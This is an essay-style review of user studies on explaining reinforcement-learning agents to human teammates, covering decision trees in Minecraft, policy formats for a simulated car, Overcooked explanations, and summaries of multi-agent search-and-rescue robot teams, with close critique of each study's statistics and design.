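Participants' ratings favoured the decision tree much more than their building times did. Novices and experts gave similar ratings, so the researchers combined the two groups. Participants considered the assistant with the decision tree more intelligent than the one that gave no explanation, felt closer to it, and rated it higher as a teammate and for how well the team worked together. They also felt closer to the assistant with status messages than to the one that gave no explanation. They did not rate the assistants significantly differently on likeability, how fluently the team worked, or how much the assistant contributed.

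People judged the assistant that displayed a tree to be more intelligent, even though all three assistants used the same policy. According to the paper's discussion, all users found this assistant more trustworthy, but in the results the difference in trust appears only among the 15 people who saw explanations of a single tree.

### The policy was written by hand

The most important limitation is that the assistant had not learned anything. Paleja and colleagues wrote its decision trees themselves, then adjusted them in a pilot study with 30 people until the assistant was highly cooperative. The study therefore tested explanation during teamwork, but not whether researchers can explain a learned policy well enough for a teammate to use it.

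The explanations were always correct because the trees were the policy. A tree fitted to a neural network may give different actions from the network, as the small LunarLander tree in the research on distal explanations often did. A learned policy may also behave in ways that don't fit into short phrases like "Craft Planks". Hand-written rules for a cooperative assistant are likely to match what people already expect, so explanations might help experts more if the agent did something strange.

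Later studies used learned policies in the cooking game Overcooked. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* found no significant effect of status messages on performance. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Munje and colleagues, 2024) tested decision trees that users could edit.

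### One driving policy in four formats

The decision tree may have failed to help the builders because they had no time to read it, or because a tree is a poor way to present a policy. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested decision trees without time pressure. They presented the policy of a simulated car on a three-lane highway as a decision tree, a paragraph of text generated from the tree, a simplified and indented version of that text, and a program made of if-else statements, all containing the same rules.

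The paper calls the car a reinforcement-learning agent, but its policy was one of 200 policies that people had specified. The policy was a tree with three levels of questions, one more than the trees in Minecraft. As in Minecraft, the explanations were exact because they described rules that someone had written.

The 231 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then saw four eight-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up. After receiving an explanation in one of the four formats, they answered the same questions again. They also rated their confidence in each answer.

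Tambwekar and Gombolay combined accuracy and confidence into one score:

score = Σ c_after δ_after − Σ c_before δ_before

Here δ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Suppose someone first gets two of the four answers right, with a confidence of 0.6 in each, for a total of 0. With the explanation, they get three right with a confidence of 0.8 in each, for a total of 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6, so their score is 1.6. But a person can also get a positive score without learning anything. If they give the same three correct answers and one wrong answer both times, and their confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.8, their total rises from 0.8 to 1.6 and they score 0.8.

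The number of correct answers avoids this problem, and it was also higher with the tree. With the tree, people answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than with the simplified text (p < 0.001; 95 per cent confidence interval about 0.5 to 2.0), and 1.1 more than with the generated text (p < 0.01). The combined score was higher with either the tree or the program than with the simplified text. The paper reports no significant difference in prediction between the tree and the program.

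These are large gains for a change of layout. A reader can follow one branch of a tree and ignore the rest, but in a paragraph they have to find the conditions that apply. No group answered the questions a second time without an explanation, so we can't tell how much any format helped beyond seeing the clips again, though we can still compare the formats with each other.

### What people preferred

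People rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree (p < 0.05) and the program (p < 0.001), although their predictions were worse with it than with the tree. They found the tree and both texts easier to use than the program. They were more willing to use an agent with the simplified text than one with the program. Trust did not differ significantly between formats.

Tambwekar and Gombolay describe a general conflict between the formats people prefer and those that help them predict, but the evidence for the tree is narrower. Of the five qualities rated, people significantly preferred text to the tree only on usefulness, and only when the text was simplified. The paper reports no significant difference in ease of use between the tree and either text.

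The more computer science experience people had, the better they predicted with the tree or the program relative to the simplified text. The text's advantage over the program in ratings of usefulness and ease of use also shrank with experience. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience, and they judged it themselves, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

People who have programmed can read a decision tree more easily, while people who play Minecraft well may not need to read it at all. An explanation could therefore suit a programmer who is new to a task but distract an experienced worker who has never programmed. "Experts" may also behave differently from one study to another if the studies define expertise differently.

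### The effect of seeing a crash

The driving study had two versions of its introductory video, both showing the same policy. The car reached a finish line in one and crashed into another car in the other.

People who saw the crash had a less favourable attitude to the agent (p < 0.05), measured with survey statements such as "using it would be pleasant" or "wise". They did not rate it significantly lower for usefulness or ease of use, and they predicted its behaviour about as well as the others. The effect on trust is unclear. One analysis suggested that the crash affected it, but the data did not meet that method's assumptions, and Tambwekar and Gombolay draw no conclusion from the result.

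A less favourable attitude was reasonable, because the car could crash. An explanation that led people to overlook this would have been more worrying. The participants also had nothing at stake, and Tambwekar and Gombolay note that people might react differently if they faced the consequences of a real car's mistakes.

### Ratings of other formats

A larger comparison of explanation types found differences in people's ratings but not in their performance, though the task involved no reinforcement-learning agent. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) asked 286 people common-sense questions about short stories. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on five of the 14 in the main task. Each person saw one of seven types of explanation or none. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves.

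Participants then rated the explanations on 30 statements, for a maximum of 210 points. Counterfactual explanations, which described how the story would have to change to make another answer the most likely, had the highest average score, 177. Examples of similar cases averaged 172, a sentence naming the most relevant feature averaged 170, and decision trees averaged 164. A table of each answer's probability came last with 145, significantly below every other type of explanation. Only counterfactual explanations scored significantly higher than no explanation.

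The group that received no explanations still gave them an average of 158 points. People in that group may have been rating the assistant's suggestions, or agreeing with statements out of politeness. A score well above the middle of this scale is therefore poor evidence that people learned anything from an explanation.

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how many questions people answered correctly, how long they took, how much they trusted the assistant or how often they followed its advice. People who gave higher ratings answered slightly more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.15). Silva and colleagues take this as a sign that explainability improves performance, but it could equally mean that people who found the questions easy also found the explanations easy to understand.

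## Explanations during play in Overcooked

Unlike the Minecraft study, three later studies tested explanations of learned policies. In each, people played the cooking game Overcooked alongside the agent. One study showed the agent's likely next moves on the screen. Another let people read and edit the agent's decision tree between rounds. In the most recent, the agent announced its current task by text or voice. Only showing the agent's likely moves clearly raised scores without changing the agent.

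### A kitchen for two cooks

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a commercial video game. Two cooks share a small kitchen. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with the object in front of them.

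The recipe is simple, so most of the difficulty comes from working with the partner. There are five original kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. In Coordination Ring, they have to agree on which direction to walk around a central counter. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for different jobs. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks can carry onions around a long counter or, less obviously, pass them across it.

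Carroll and colleagues use a small example to explain why an agent needs to anticipate a partner more than it would an opponent. In a competitive game, an agent that plans for its opponent's best move expects 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, an agent that plans for its partner's best move expects 8 points, but the team gets 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

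Agents that had trained by playing with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies and much worse with a program that imitated people. In a test with 60 real people, an agent that had trained with a model of human play scored significantly higher than agents that had trained only with other agents. In the Coordination Ring layout, the agents trained without the human model usually moved in only one direction for each part of the job, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. People learned to work around such habits as they played, but an explanation might save them some of those collisions.

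But knowing the agent's habits may not be enough. In Paleja and colleagues' example from Coordination Ring, a person put an ingredient on the central counter for one of Carroll's agents to pick up. The agent stood still for about 80 per cent of the remaining game, and the team scored nothing. When the person adapted to the agent, and each cook carried ingredients to the pots without the other's help, the team scored only 40.

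### Arrows for the partner's next moves

In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network to predict the agent's moves without changing the agent. This predictor needs only recordings of the agent's games, so it can work even when nobody can inspect the agent's policy.

The researchers recorded the agent playing with a copy of itself and with other agents. They used three versions of each other agent, taken from the points in training when it earned 35, 70 and 100 per cent of its best score, so the recordings included both weak and strong partners. They trained the predictor on about 500,000 steps of play.

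During a game, the predictor takes the last ten steps as input and estimates the agent's next three actions. With six possible actions at each step, there are 6³ = 216 possible sequences. To make learning easier, Wang and colleagues had the network predict each of the three actions separately, by maximising

log F₁(a₁) + log F₂(a₂) + log F₃(a₃)

where F₁(a₁) is the probability that the network gave to the action the agent actually took next, and F₂ and F₃ do the same for the following two steps. The simplification can produce a route that the agent would never take. Suppose it goes right and then down 40 per cent of the time, up and then left 30 per cent, and up and then right 30 per cent. The most likely first move is up and the most likely second move is down, so the screen would show up and then down.

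The game showed the predictions as a trail of arrows and icons that changed in size and transparency. Wang and colleagues divided 87 people into three groups. One group saw no predictions, one saw random predictions and one saw the trained network's predictions. Everyone played ten 80-second games, two in each of five kitchens. In each kitchen, they played one game with a partner trained only with copies of itself and one with a partner trained by fictitious co-play, which pairs an agent with many partners of different skill so that it learns to cooperate more flexibly.

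The table shows the percentage of individual actions that the network predicted correctly during these games.

| Kitchen | Self-play agent | Co-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 82 | 87 |
| Double Rings | 62 | 78 |
| Double Counters | 66 | 77 |
| Matrix | 60 | 77 |
| Clear Division | 78 | 83 |

The actions in a trail are all correct less often than a single action is. If each action is predicted with 80 per cent accuracy, all three could be correct 40 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on how often the errors fall in the same trail. Predictions were less accurate with people than with artificial partners in eight of the ten cases, probably because people play in more varied ways.

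In the first four kitchens, people who saw the trained predictions scored significantly higher than people who saw none, even after correcting for multiple tests. These tests compared one game per person with a given agent, so they avoid the problem of repeated answers. Random arrows didn't raise scores, which suggests the benefit came from the information in the arrows and not from having something extra on the screen. The paper charts the scores but doesn't give the averages, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

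The same people played in all the kitchens, so the four results are not independent. If the group with trained predictions happened to include better players, it would tend to do better everywhere. But scores did not differ significantly in Clear Division, which counts against this explanation. There, one cook can fill the pots while the other serves, and their routes hardly cross. The arrows helped where the cooks could get in each other's way, as one would expect if the arrows helped people anticipate the agent.

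Wang and colleagues describe cases where the agent's route was hard to guess. In one, an agent took a longer route to the serving counter because the person was standing on the shorter one. In another, the co-play agent went around the person, while the self-play agent headed straight for the person's cell. The arrows did not show why the agents made these choices, but in a game this fast, a person who can see which way the partner is going may not need to know why.

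### Ratings of good and bad predictions

After each game, participants rated the agent, the predictor, how efficiently the team worked, and how well they could predict the agent's intentions, each from 1 to 7. The analysis covers the four kitchens where scores improved.

People were more satisfied with the trained predictor than with the random one, with both the self-play agent (p = 0.021) and the co-play agent (p < 0.001). People with the trained predictor also felt better able to predict the agent than people with random or no predictions did. They gave their team higher efficiency ratings than people with random predictions did, but the advantage over no predictions was not clear. Satisfaction with the agent itself didn't differ, which is reasonable because the agents were the same whichever predictions people saw.

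These tests are less reliable than the tests of scores because they treated each person's four ratings as independent. If ratings from the same person were correlated at 0.5, the 226 ratings in the self-play comparison would provide only as much information as about 90 independent ones. The p-value would then rise from 0.021 to about 0.14, while the result for the co-play agent would remain significant.

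Even random arrows tended to get a satisfaction rating of 3 or 4. Wang and colleagues had not told anyone that the arrows were random, and each person saw only one kind of predictor. The middling ratings may only reflect that people had nothing to compare the arrows with.

### A partner whose tree people can edit

Arrows can help a person adapt to the agent, but they can't make the agent adapt in return. Paleja and colleagues let people change the agent's policy, a decision tree trained by reinforcement learning.

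Ordinary yes-or-no questions are hard to train because a small change to a question usually has no effect on the answer. The researchers therefore started with soft questions, each with the answer

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is a list of 13 facts about the kitchen, such as what each cook is holding. Training adjusts the weights w and the threshold b, and α sets how sharply the answer moves from 0 to 1. When the tree chooses an action, the software keeps only one fact per question and rounds the answer to yes or no. It still uses the version without these simplifications to work out how to adjust w and b.

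Training began with trees of 256 end points. Software then removed branches that the agent could never reach. For example, if a tree checks twice in a row whether a pot is full, a "yes" at the first check means the agent can never reach the "no" branch of the second. This left two end points for one kitchen and three for the other. Each end point holds probabilities for several jobs, such as fetching an onion, so a reader can see how likely each job is but can't always tell what the agent will do next.

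Fifty people, ten in each condition, played four rounds in each of two kitchens.

| Partner | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|
| Editable tree | The person changed its questions, actions or probabilities |
| Retrained tree | Software trained it for five minutes to suit the person's play, then showed the tree |
| Visible fixed tree | The person looked at the tree |
| Hidden fixed tree | The person waited |
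| Neural network | The person waited |

The neural network, trained by fictitious co-play, was the opaque partner. It was also a better cook. With simulated partners, it averaged 403 points in the first kitchen, against 315 for the tree, and 295 against 171 in the second. (These scores aren't comparable with Carroll's, because the researchers changed the reward for a soup and gave points for smaller steps.)

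The first kitchen was Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to pass items to each other. Based on each person's best round, teams with the neural network scored significantly higher than teams with any of the trees. No group improved significantly from the first round to the fourth. The average score of people who edited their tree fell after the first round and rose again in the last. Several of them beat the best neural-network team in the third and fourth rounds, so editing seems to have worked very well for some people and badly for others.

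The second kitchen, Optional Collaboration, let the cooks work alone but gave more points for soups that mixed onions and tomatoes, which were easier to make by working together. People paired with the neural network did significantly better than those paired with the retrained tree or either fixed tree, but not significantly better than those with the editable tree. People who could edit the tree did better than people who could only look at it, both in their best round and in their last. Only the editing and retraining groups improved significantly over the four rounds (p < 0.01 for each).

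The network started with a better policy, a problem Paleja and colleagues acknowledge, so these results don't show that opacity helps. Comparing the visible and hidden fixed trees is a cleaner test of explanation, because both groups worked with the same policy. Seeing the tree gave no significant advantage. But with ten people per group, the study was likely to detect only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations. The trees were also so small that one or two questions described the whole policy, and people who couldn't see the tree may have learned as much by watching the agent.

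Editing may have helped by improving the partner's policy rather than people's understanding of it. Someone can try a change, see the score rise and keep it without knowing why it worked. Pairing each edited tree with a new player who couldn't see it would show how much of the gain came from the policy alone.

Participants who knew more about decision trees improved more in the second kitchen (p < 0.01). Programming experience similarly helped people read trees in the driving study. Ratings of the editing tool averaged 58 and ranged from poor to good. People who edited their tree rated the teamwork as more fluent than people whose tree was hidden, but their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people with the neural network.

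No group came close to the best known score in Optional Collaboration. Two simple hand-written programs scored 408 when they shared ingredients and 306 when they worked separately. A person may see that sharing would raise the score and still be unable to do it if the agent has not learned to share.

### Announcing the current job

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, by Mateus Fernandes and Alberto Sardinha, tested status explanations like those in Minecraft, but with a learned, two-level policy. The manager, π(z | o), uses the agent's observation o to choose one of twelve sub-tasks z, such as "place onion in pot" or "serve soup". The worker, π(a | o, z), then chooses each move a to carry out that sub-task. The explanation can therefore name the manager's actual choice without a separate predictor.

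The manager chooses again at every time step, ten times a second. In a pilot study with eight graduate students, messages at every step came too fast to read and often changed for no useful reason. Fernandes and Sardinha then limited messages to four situations:

- **Blocking:** the person is on or near the agent's path. The agent announces that it is moving around them, or asks to get past.
- **Critical path:** the agent chooses a sub-task that the next soup depends on, such as adding the last onion.
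- **Distance:** the agent has moved a set number of cells since its last message.
- **Sub-task change:** the manager switches to a different sub-task.

After any message, the agent stayed silent for at least six seconds. In an 80-second game, it could give at most 14 messages.

The 38 participants, most of them experienced gamers, each played four games in the Counter Circuit layout. One group got no messages, one saw each message for four seconds in a bar at the bottom of the screen, and one heard a synthetic voice read the same messages.

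| Group | People | Average score | Improvement per game | Bond with the agent (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 14 | 125.0 | 4.6 | 4.65 |
| Text | 14 | 112.9 | 8.0 | 4.26 |
| Voice | 10 | 116.0 | 11.2 | 3.23 |

The two explanation groups together averaged 114 points, 11 fewer than the group without messages, or about half the value of a soup. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136), and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 25 points worse with explanations to 4 points better. The text and voice groups did not differ significantly in score (p = 0.745) or workload.

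The study could reliably detect only large differences, of at least 0.86 standard deviations between explanations and no explanations and 1.12 between text and voice. The observed difference between explanations and no explanations was 0.51 standard deviations. The results therefore don't show that the messages were harmless or that text and voice work equally well. The difference was in the same direction as in the Minecraft study, where experts built more slowly with explanations, but this study had too few inexperienced players to test whether beginners would benefit.

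### Faster improvement from a lower start

People with explanations improved by 9.3 points per game on average, compared with 4.6 for people without them (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent. A less favourable reading is that people with explanations seem to have started well behind and nearly caught up. If the table's scores are averages over all four games, the fitted line rises from about 100 points to 128 for people with explanations, and from about 118 to 132 for people without them.

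The messages may have distracted people at first, until they learned to use or ignore them. The explanation groups may also have included slower starters, who had more room to improve. Scoring everyone on a practice game without messages would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

The result is also sensitive to single participants. In Fernandes and Sardinha's earlier extended abstract, the group without messages improved by 5.39 points per game, and the comparison had a p-value of 0.158. The degrees of freedom in the two versions imply that the later analysis included one more person. If that person was in the group without messages and their scores fell by about 6 points per game, that would explain the change in the group's average. The study does not establish any of the differences in performance it reports.

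### When the agent announces one thing and does another

The clearest result was that the voice group rated their bond with the agent significantly lower than the text group (p = 0.017) and the group without messages (p < 0.001) did. The overall difference between groups remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing 13 scales.

Fernandes and Sardinha think this happened because the agent announced plans and then dropped them. The manager doesn't commit to a sub-task, so it may choose another a tenth of a second after the announcement. A voice was much harder to miss than a line of text at the bottom of the screen. On this account, speech also made the agent seem like a teammate, so people took its announcements as promises and felt let down when it broke them.

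Some participants' comments support this. One person in the text group complained that in the last two games the agent kept announcing one thing and doing another. Another noticed the messages only in the final game. A person in the voice group had expected to become more synchronised with the agent but felt that it blocked them more each time. However, the complaint about the agent's announcements came from the text group, whose bond ratings were not significantly lower than those of people without messages.

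A stronger test would compare each announcement with what the agent did next, count the plans it dropped, and check whether people who heard more of those plans gave lower ratings. The paper reports no such count. It also can't rule out the voice itself as the cause, because each participant's web browser generated the speech and the quality varied. People might have disliked a poor synthetic voice even if the agent had carried out every plan it announced.

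The voice group's ratings also come from only ten people. Fernandes and Sardinha recruited 41 people and assigned them in balanced blocks of six. If they assigned all 41 this way, each group started with 13 or 14 people, so all three people they later excluded came from the voice group. The extended abstract, based on essentially the same participants, reported no significant effects on ratings of the agent or the collaboration. The bond result therefore appears only in the later analysis and needs replication with a standard voice.

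The six-second limit could have made the problem worse, because the manager makes about 60 new choices in that time and the agent can't tell the person that its plan has changed. Wang's arrows could change with the game, so a wrong forecast could be replaced quickly. One remedy would be to let the agent withdraw an announcement before the six seconds are up. Fernandes and Sardinha instead propose a manager that keeps each choice for longer, along with a model of the human partner.

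The announcements were faithful because they named the sub-task that the manager had chosen. But the agent's current choice can be a poor guide to what it will do over the next few seconds. Wang's predictor had no access to the agent's reasons, yet its forecasts were accurate enough to help. Accurate forecasts may matter more to a teammate deciding where to step than access to the agent's decision process.

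### None of the studies tested people's predictions

None of the three studies directly measured whether people could predict the agent. Wang and colleagues came closest by asking people to rate how well they could predict its intentions, but did not check whether they were right. People in the Ms. Pacman study were often confident and wrong. Because the arrows were on the screen during play, the ratings also don't show whether people had learned the agent's habits. Hiding the arrows and asking people to predict the agent's next move would test whether they had.

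Without such a test, it is hard to know what to fix. If the announcements lowered scores, they may have distracted people who knew what the agent would do, in which case the agent should make fewer of them. Or they may have led people to expect the wrong action, in which case the agent's actions need to match its announcements. Similarly, people who saw Paleja's fixed tree may have learned nothing from it, or may have learned to predict the agent without this improving their scores.

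*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), which still uses the five original kitchens, tests whether a trained agent can predict its partner's next action. Asking people the same question would mean pausing the game, but researchers could do this after the last scored round. They could also count collisions from the game's records without interrupting anyone. When two cooks try to enter the same cell, neither moves, so a person who anticipates the agent should lose fewer steps to collisions.

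## Predicting teams of agents in search and rescue

A fire officer who sends several robots into a building has more to predict than someone watching one agent. The officer needs to know which robot will do each task, in what order, and which tasks will take two robots together. The number of possible actions also grows quickly with team size, so if each robot can choose from five actions, a team of four has 5⁴ = 625 combinations at every step.

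In some teams, control is centralised, and one policy chooses each robot's action after considering every robot's situation. In a decentralised team, each robot has its own policy and acts on what it can observe nearby. Boggess (2025) writes in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that both kinds are difficult to explain because the explanation has to show how the agents cooperate without overwhelming the user with detail. Kayla Boggess, Sarit Kraus and Lu Feng tested explanations of robot teams in four user studies across three papers. Their main example is a search-and-rescue mission in which robots fight fires, remove obstacles and rescue victims.

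### A chart of the most likely run

In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) reduced each moment to yes-or-no facts, such as whether a robot has detected the victim. Software then recorded a trained team and counted how often each combination of facts led to another. With three robots and three tasks, this gave 63 combinations and 577 transitions between them, too many for a person to read.

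The software therefore finds the single most probable route from the start to the completion of all tasks. A route's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the software looks for the route with the smallest sum of −log p. It presents the result as a chart:

| Robot | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot 1 | – | Remove obstacle | – |
| Ground robot 2 | Rescue victim | Remove obstacle | – |
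| Drone | Rescue victim | – | Fight fire |

The most probable route may still be uncommon. This one has seven steps, so if each had a probability of 0.9, the team would follow the whole route less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

The software also answers questions about when robots do something, why they don't do it in a particular situation, and what they do under given conditions. For a "when" question, it finds the shortest combination of facts that distinguishes the recorded situations in which the robots took the action from those in which they didn't. With several robots, that combination can include coincidental facts. One answer was that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 does not detect the fire.

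Boggess and colleagues added a filter that keeps only the relevant robots and facts. People have to tell the software what is relevant, including which robots must cooperate on each task. As with the hand-drawn StarCraft II graphs, part of the answer comes from human knowledge of the task rather than from the policy.

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) points out that these answers look like local explanations but describe likely paths, not one particular run. It also judges them reliable because they come directly from the part of the system that produces the behaviour. That judgement is too generous, because the software works from samples of the team's behaviour and can miss rare behaviour.

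In the user study, 116 people answered multiple-choice questions while looking at the explanation. They averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 2 with the chart and 0.9 with an animation of the same run. When the explanations were filtered answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions, they averaged 5.2 out of 6, compared with 2.3 when those answers were unfiltered. The published degrees of freedom imply that the statistical tests treated every response as independent, but both differences are large enough to remain clear if the tests use one score per person.

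The unfiltered answers were a weak baseline. In the paper's sample questions, the "when" and "why not" questions have two options each and the "what" question has six. If all the questions followed this pattern, guessing would score about 2.3 out of 6, the same as people scored with the unfiltered answers.

People rated the filtered answers significantly higher on all seven qualities in the questionnaire, including understanding, satisfaction and trust. They rated the chart significantly higher than the animation only for completeness. The chart's average rating for understanding was no higher than the animation's, although people answered twice as many questions correctly with the chart.

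### Asking for a different plan

A user who sees the chart may wonder why the robots don't do the tasks in another order. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, developed software to answer such questions. For example, a user might ask why robots I and II don't clear the obstacle first and leave robot II to fight the fire by itself afterwards. The software turns this into a logical formula:

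P>0[◇(obstacle removed by I and II ∧ ◇(fire fought by II))]

Here ◇ means "eventually" and P>0 means "with probability above zero". The software searches the recorded behaviour for a run that fits. If it finds none, it runs the policy again from the situations that came closest. If that fails too, it explains the first task that went wrong, changes the plan just enough to fix it, and repeats this until the plan works.

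In the paper's example, the user proposes a plan with two faults, and the software explains both. The robots cannot remove the obstacle before fighting the fire, and robot I cannot rescue the victim without robot III. But "cannot" means only that the software never observed the robots doing so. The explanation would be the same if the team could remove the obstacle first but had learned to always start with the fire. An officer might then wrongly conclude that nobody can move the obstacle while the fire is burning.

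The study's 88 participants saw the team's plan, an alternative that would fail and an explanation of why, then judged whether a third plan would work. They averaged 3.1 correct answers out of 4 with the new explanations and 0.6 with explanations from an adapted single-agent method. Choosing "yes" or "no" at random would have averaged 2, but participants could also answer "not sure".

People did so badly with the older method partly because it explained only the first fault. In the paper's example, the third plan corrects the order of the tasks but still has robot I rescue the victim alone. Someone who had read only about the order would probably approve the plan, and Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that such a person could not answer correctly. The result is good evidence that an incomplete explanation can mislead people, but it doesn't show how much the new explanations would help compared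 with no explanation.

The paper reports significantly higher ratings for understanding, satisfaction, detail and actionability. However, the test statistics for understanding and detail (Z = −1.6 for both) would normally give p-values of about 0.11, so only the differences in satisfaction and actionability look significant. Ratings of completeness did not differ significantly. Boggess and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know how many faults a plan had, so they couldn't tell when an explanation had left some out.

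### Keeping only the order that is certain

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* deals with teams whose robots have no shared clock. Each robot records only the tasks it took part in. From these records, the software can put one robot's tasks in order, but often can't determine whether another robot's task came before or after them.

It combines the records in a Hasse diagram, which shows each task as a point labelled with the robots that did it. An arrow from one task to another means that the first came earlier. The software goes through each robot's record and draws an arrow from each task to the next. If a task already has a point, the software adds the robot's name to it. It then deletes redundant arrows. For example, if the fire came before the obstacle and the obstacle before the victim, an arrow from the fire to the victim is redundant.

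Suppose robots A and B have two tasks, a fire and a victim. In one team, A fights the fire and B rescues the victim alone. In another, A fights the fire and then helps B with the rescue. If every run of each team looks the same, the software should produce results like these:

| | Separate tasks | Joint rescue |
|---|---|---|
| A's record | Fire | Fire, victim |
| B's record | Victim | Victim |
| Summary | No arrow between the tasks | Fire → victim |
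| When do the robots rescue the victim? | The fire *may* have to be out | The fire *must* be out |
| Why don't they rescue the victim while the fire is burning? | The fire *may* have to be out first | The fire has to be out first |
| What happens after the fire is out? | They *may* rescue the victim | They rescue the victim |

The software can draw an arrow showing the order of the two tasks when the robots rescue the victim together, because robot A's record then links the tasks. When the robots work separately, neither record contains both tasks, so the order is unknown.

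To answer questions, the software simulates many runs and makes a diagram of each. For "when" questions, it again looks for the shortest combination of facts that separates success from everything else, but marks a task as "may" if its order is unknown. For "why not" questions, it compares the user's situation with successful runs and lists what is missing. For "what" questions, it lists the tasks that come directly afterwards, then any whose order is unknown.

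Both "may" and "must" can mislead. Even if B always waited for A to put out the fire, the answer would still be "may", because nothing in the records links the two tasks. "Must" might describe a habit rather than a requirement, as "cannot" might in the earlier explanations.

Some of the uncertainty comes from how the researchers recorded the robots. The 2022 study used one of the same training algorithms, which produces robots that act on local observations, but its software recorded all the robots' situations together at each step, which preserved the order of their tasks. Timestamping the recordings with a shared clock would remove the uncertainty about a past run, though the next run might still go differently.

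### Twenty people and the likeliest plans

Twenty people tested the summaries without seeing the diagrams themselves. The new summaries showed the three most common plans from 100 runs, each with its percentage, a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of rules about the order of tasks. The baseline, which came from a single-agent method, showed a separate flowchart for each robot with its most likely sequence of tasks highlighted.

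Everyone answered six questions with each of the two types of summary. The questions covered which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. People averaged 4.25 correct answers with the new summaries and 3.10 with the flowcharts (p ≤ 0.01). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain is about 0.6 to 1.7 questions.

With the flowcharts, people have to work out for themselves how the robots cooperate. The flowcharts can also suggest a plan that the team rarely follows, because the robots' most likely sequences may come from different runs. But the new summaries also used a different format, and a table with short rules may be easier to read than several flowcharts. Presenting the baseline's information in a table would have separated the effect of content from the effect of format.

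Before asking for ratings, the researchers told participants how accurate their answers had been. Even so, participants rated the new summaries significantly higher only for completeness (p ≤ 0.04), and this difference would not be significant after correcting for the seven qualities tested. The researchers suggest people liked the flowcharts because the format was familiar. Response times were similar for both types of summary, although people answered some questions faster with the new one.

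### Predicting from "must" and "may"

The researchers tested answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions about a team of four robots with four tasks on another 21 people. As a baseline, they ran an older single-agent method on each robot separately and merged the results. Each person answered two prediction questions of each type with each method.

| Question type | What participants did | Gain with new explanations (standard deviations) |
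|---|---|---|
| When | Read the conditions for a task and made a prediction from a map | 2.16 |
| Why not | Read why a task failed on one map and predicted what would happen on another | 2.96 |
| What | Chose all the tasks that could come next | 2.69 |

All three gains were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.01). The paper shows the average scores only in a chart, but its statistics imply that at least 18 of the 21 people scored higher with the new explanations on each type of question.

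These gains partly reflect the design of the test. In the sample "what" question, the explanation lists two tasks that will come next and one that may. Participants have to select every task that "could occur", which they can do by copying the list. The baseline never includes uncertain tasks, so someone who relied on it would leave out the third task and answer wrongly. The sample "why not" question also offers "maybe" as an option, which people are unlikely to choose if their explanation never mentions uncertainty.

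The study shows that people can use the distinction between "must" and "may" after a short introduction. A stronger test would hide the explanation, start a new run and ask people how likely each task is to come next. Researchers could then check whether "may" makes people's forecasts more accurate or just less definite.

Despite the extra information, people were more satisfied with the new explanations, rating them significantly higher on all seven qualities. The researchers also report that the extra information did not increase response times, but they don't give the times, and a study of 21 people could miss a modest delay. Some of the new explanations were also shorter. In simulations with nine robots and seven tasks, the new answer to a "when" question had 11 conditions, while the baseline's had 54.

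### Small maps and no part in the mission

The explanations could become much harder to use with larger teams. The 2022 study used grids of 3 by 6 and 6 by 6 cells. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the newer software answered a "when" question with no certain conditions and 153 possible ones, too many for anyone to use during a rescue. In the largest search-and-rescue simulation, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so there was no most common plan for a summary to show.

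Boggess planned to use a language model to shorten the explanations and to guard against invented details. The published paper leaves the use of language models to future work.

None of the four user studies tested people working with the robots. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* describes an operator in the field who uses the answers to prioritise urgent tasks and allocate resources, but its participants only answered survey questions. The researchers chose which questions the software would answer, so the studies don't show whether an operator would know what to ask. The explanations also don't cover how the robots would respond if a person joined the mission.

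Some evidence comes from people who did work with several robots. In a simulated warehouse, Chandan and colleagues had people make deliveries alongside robots while an augmented-reality display showed what the robots were doing and planned to do. People find such a display useless when it shows too little and hard to process when it shows too much, so the researchers trained software on 6,000 demonstrations to choose what to display and when. Teams worked significantly more efficiently with this software than with the comparison displays.
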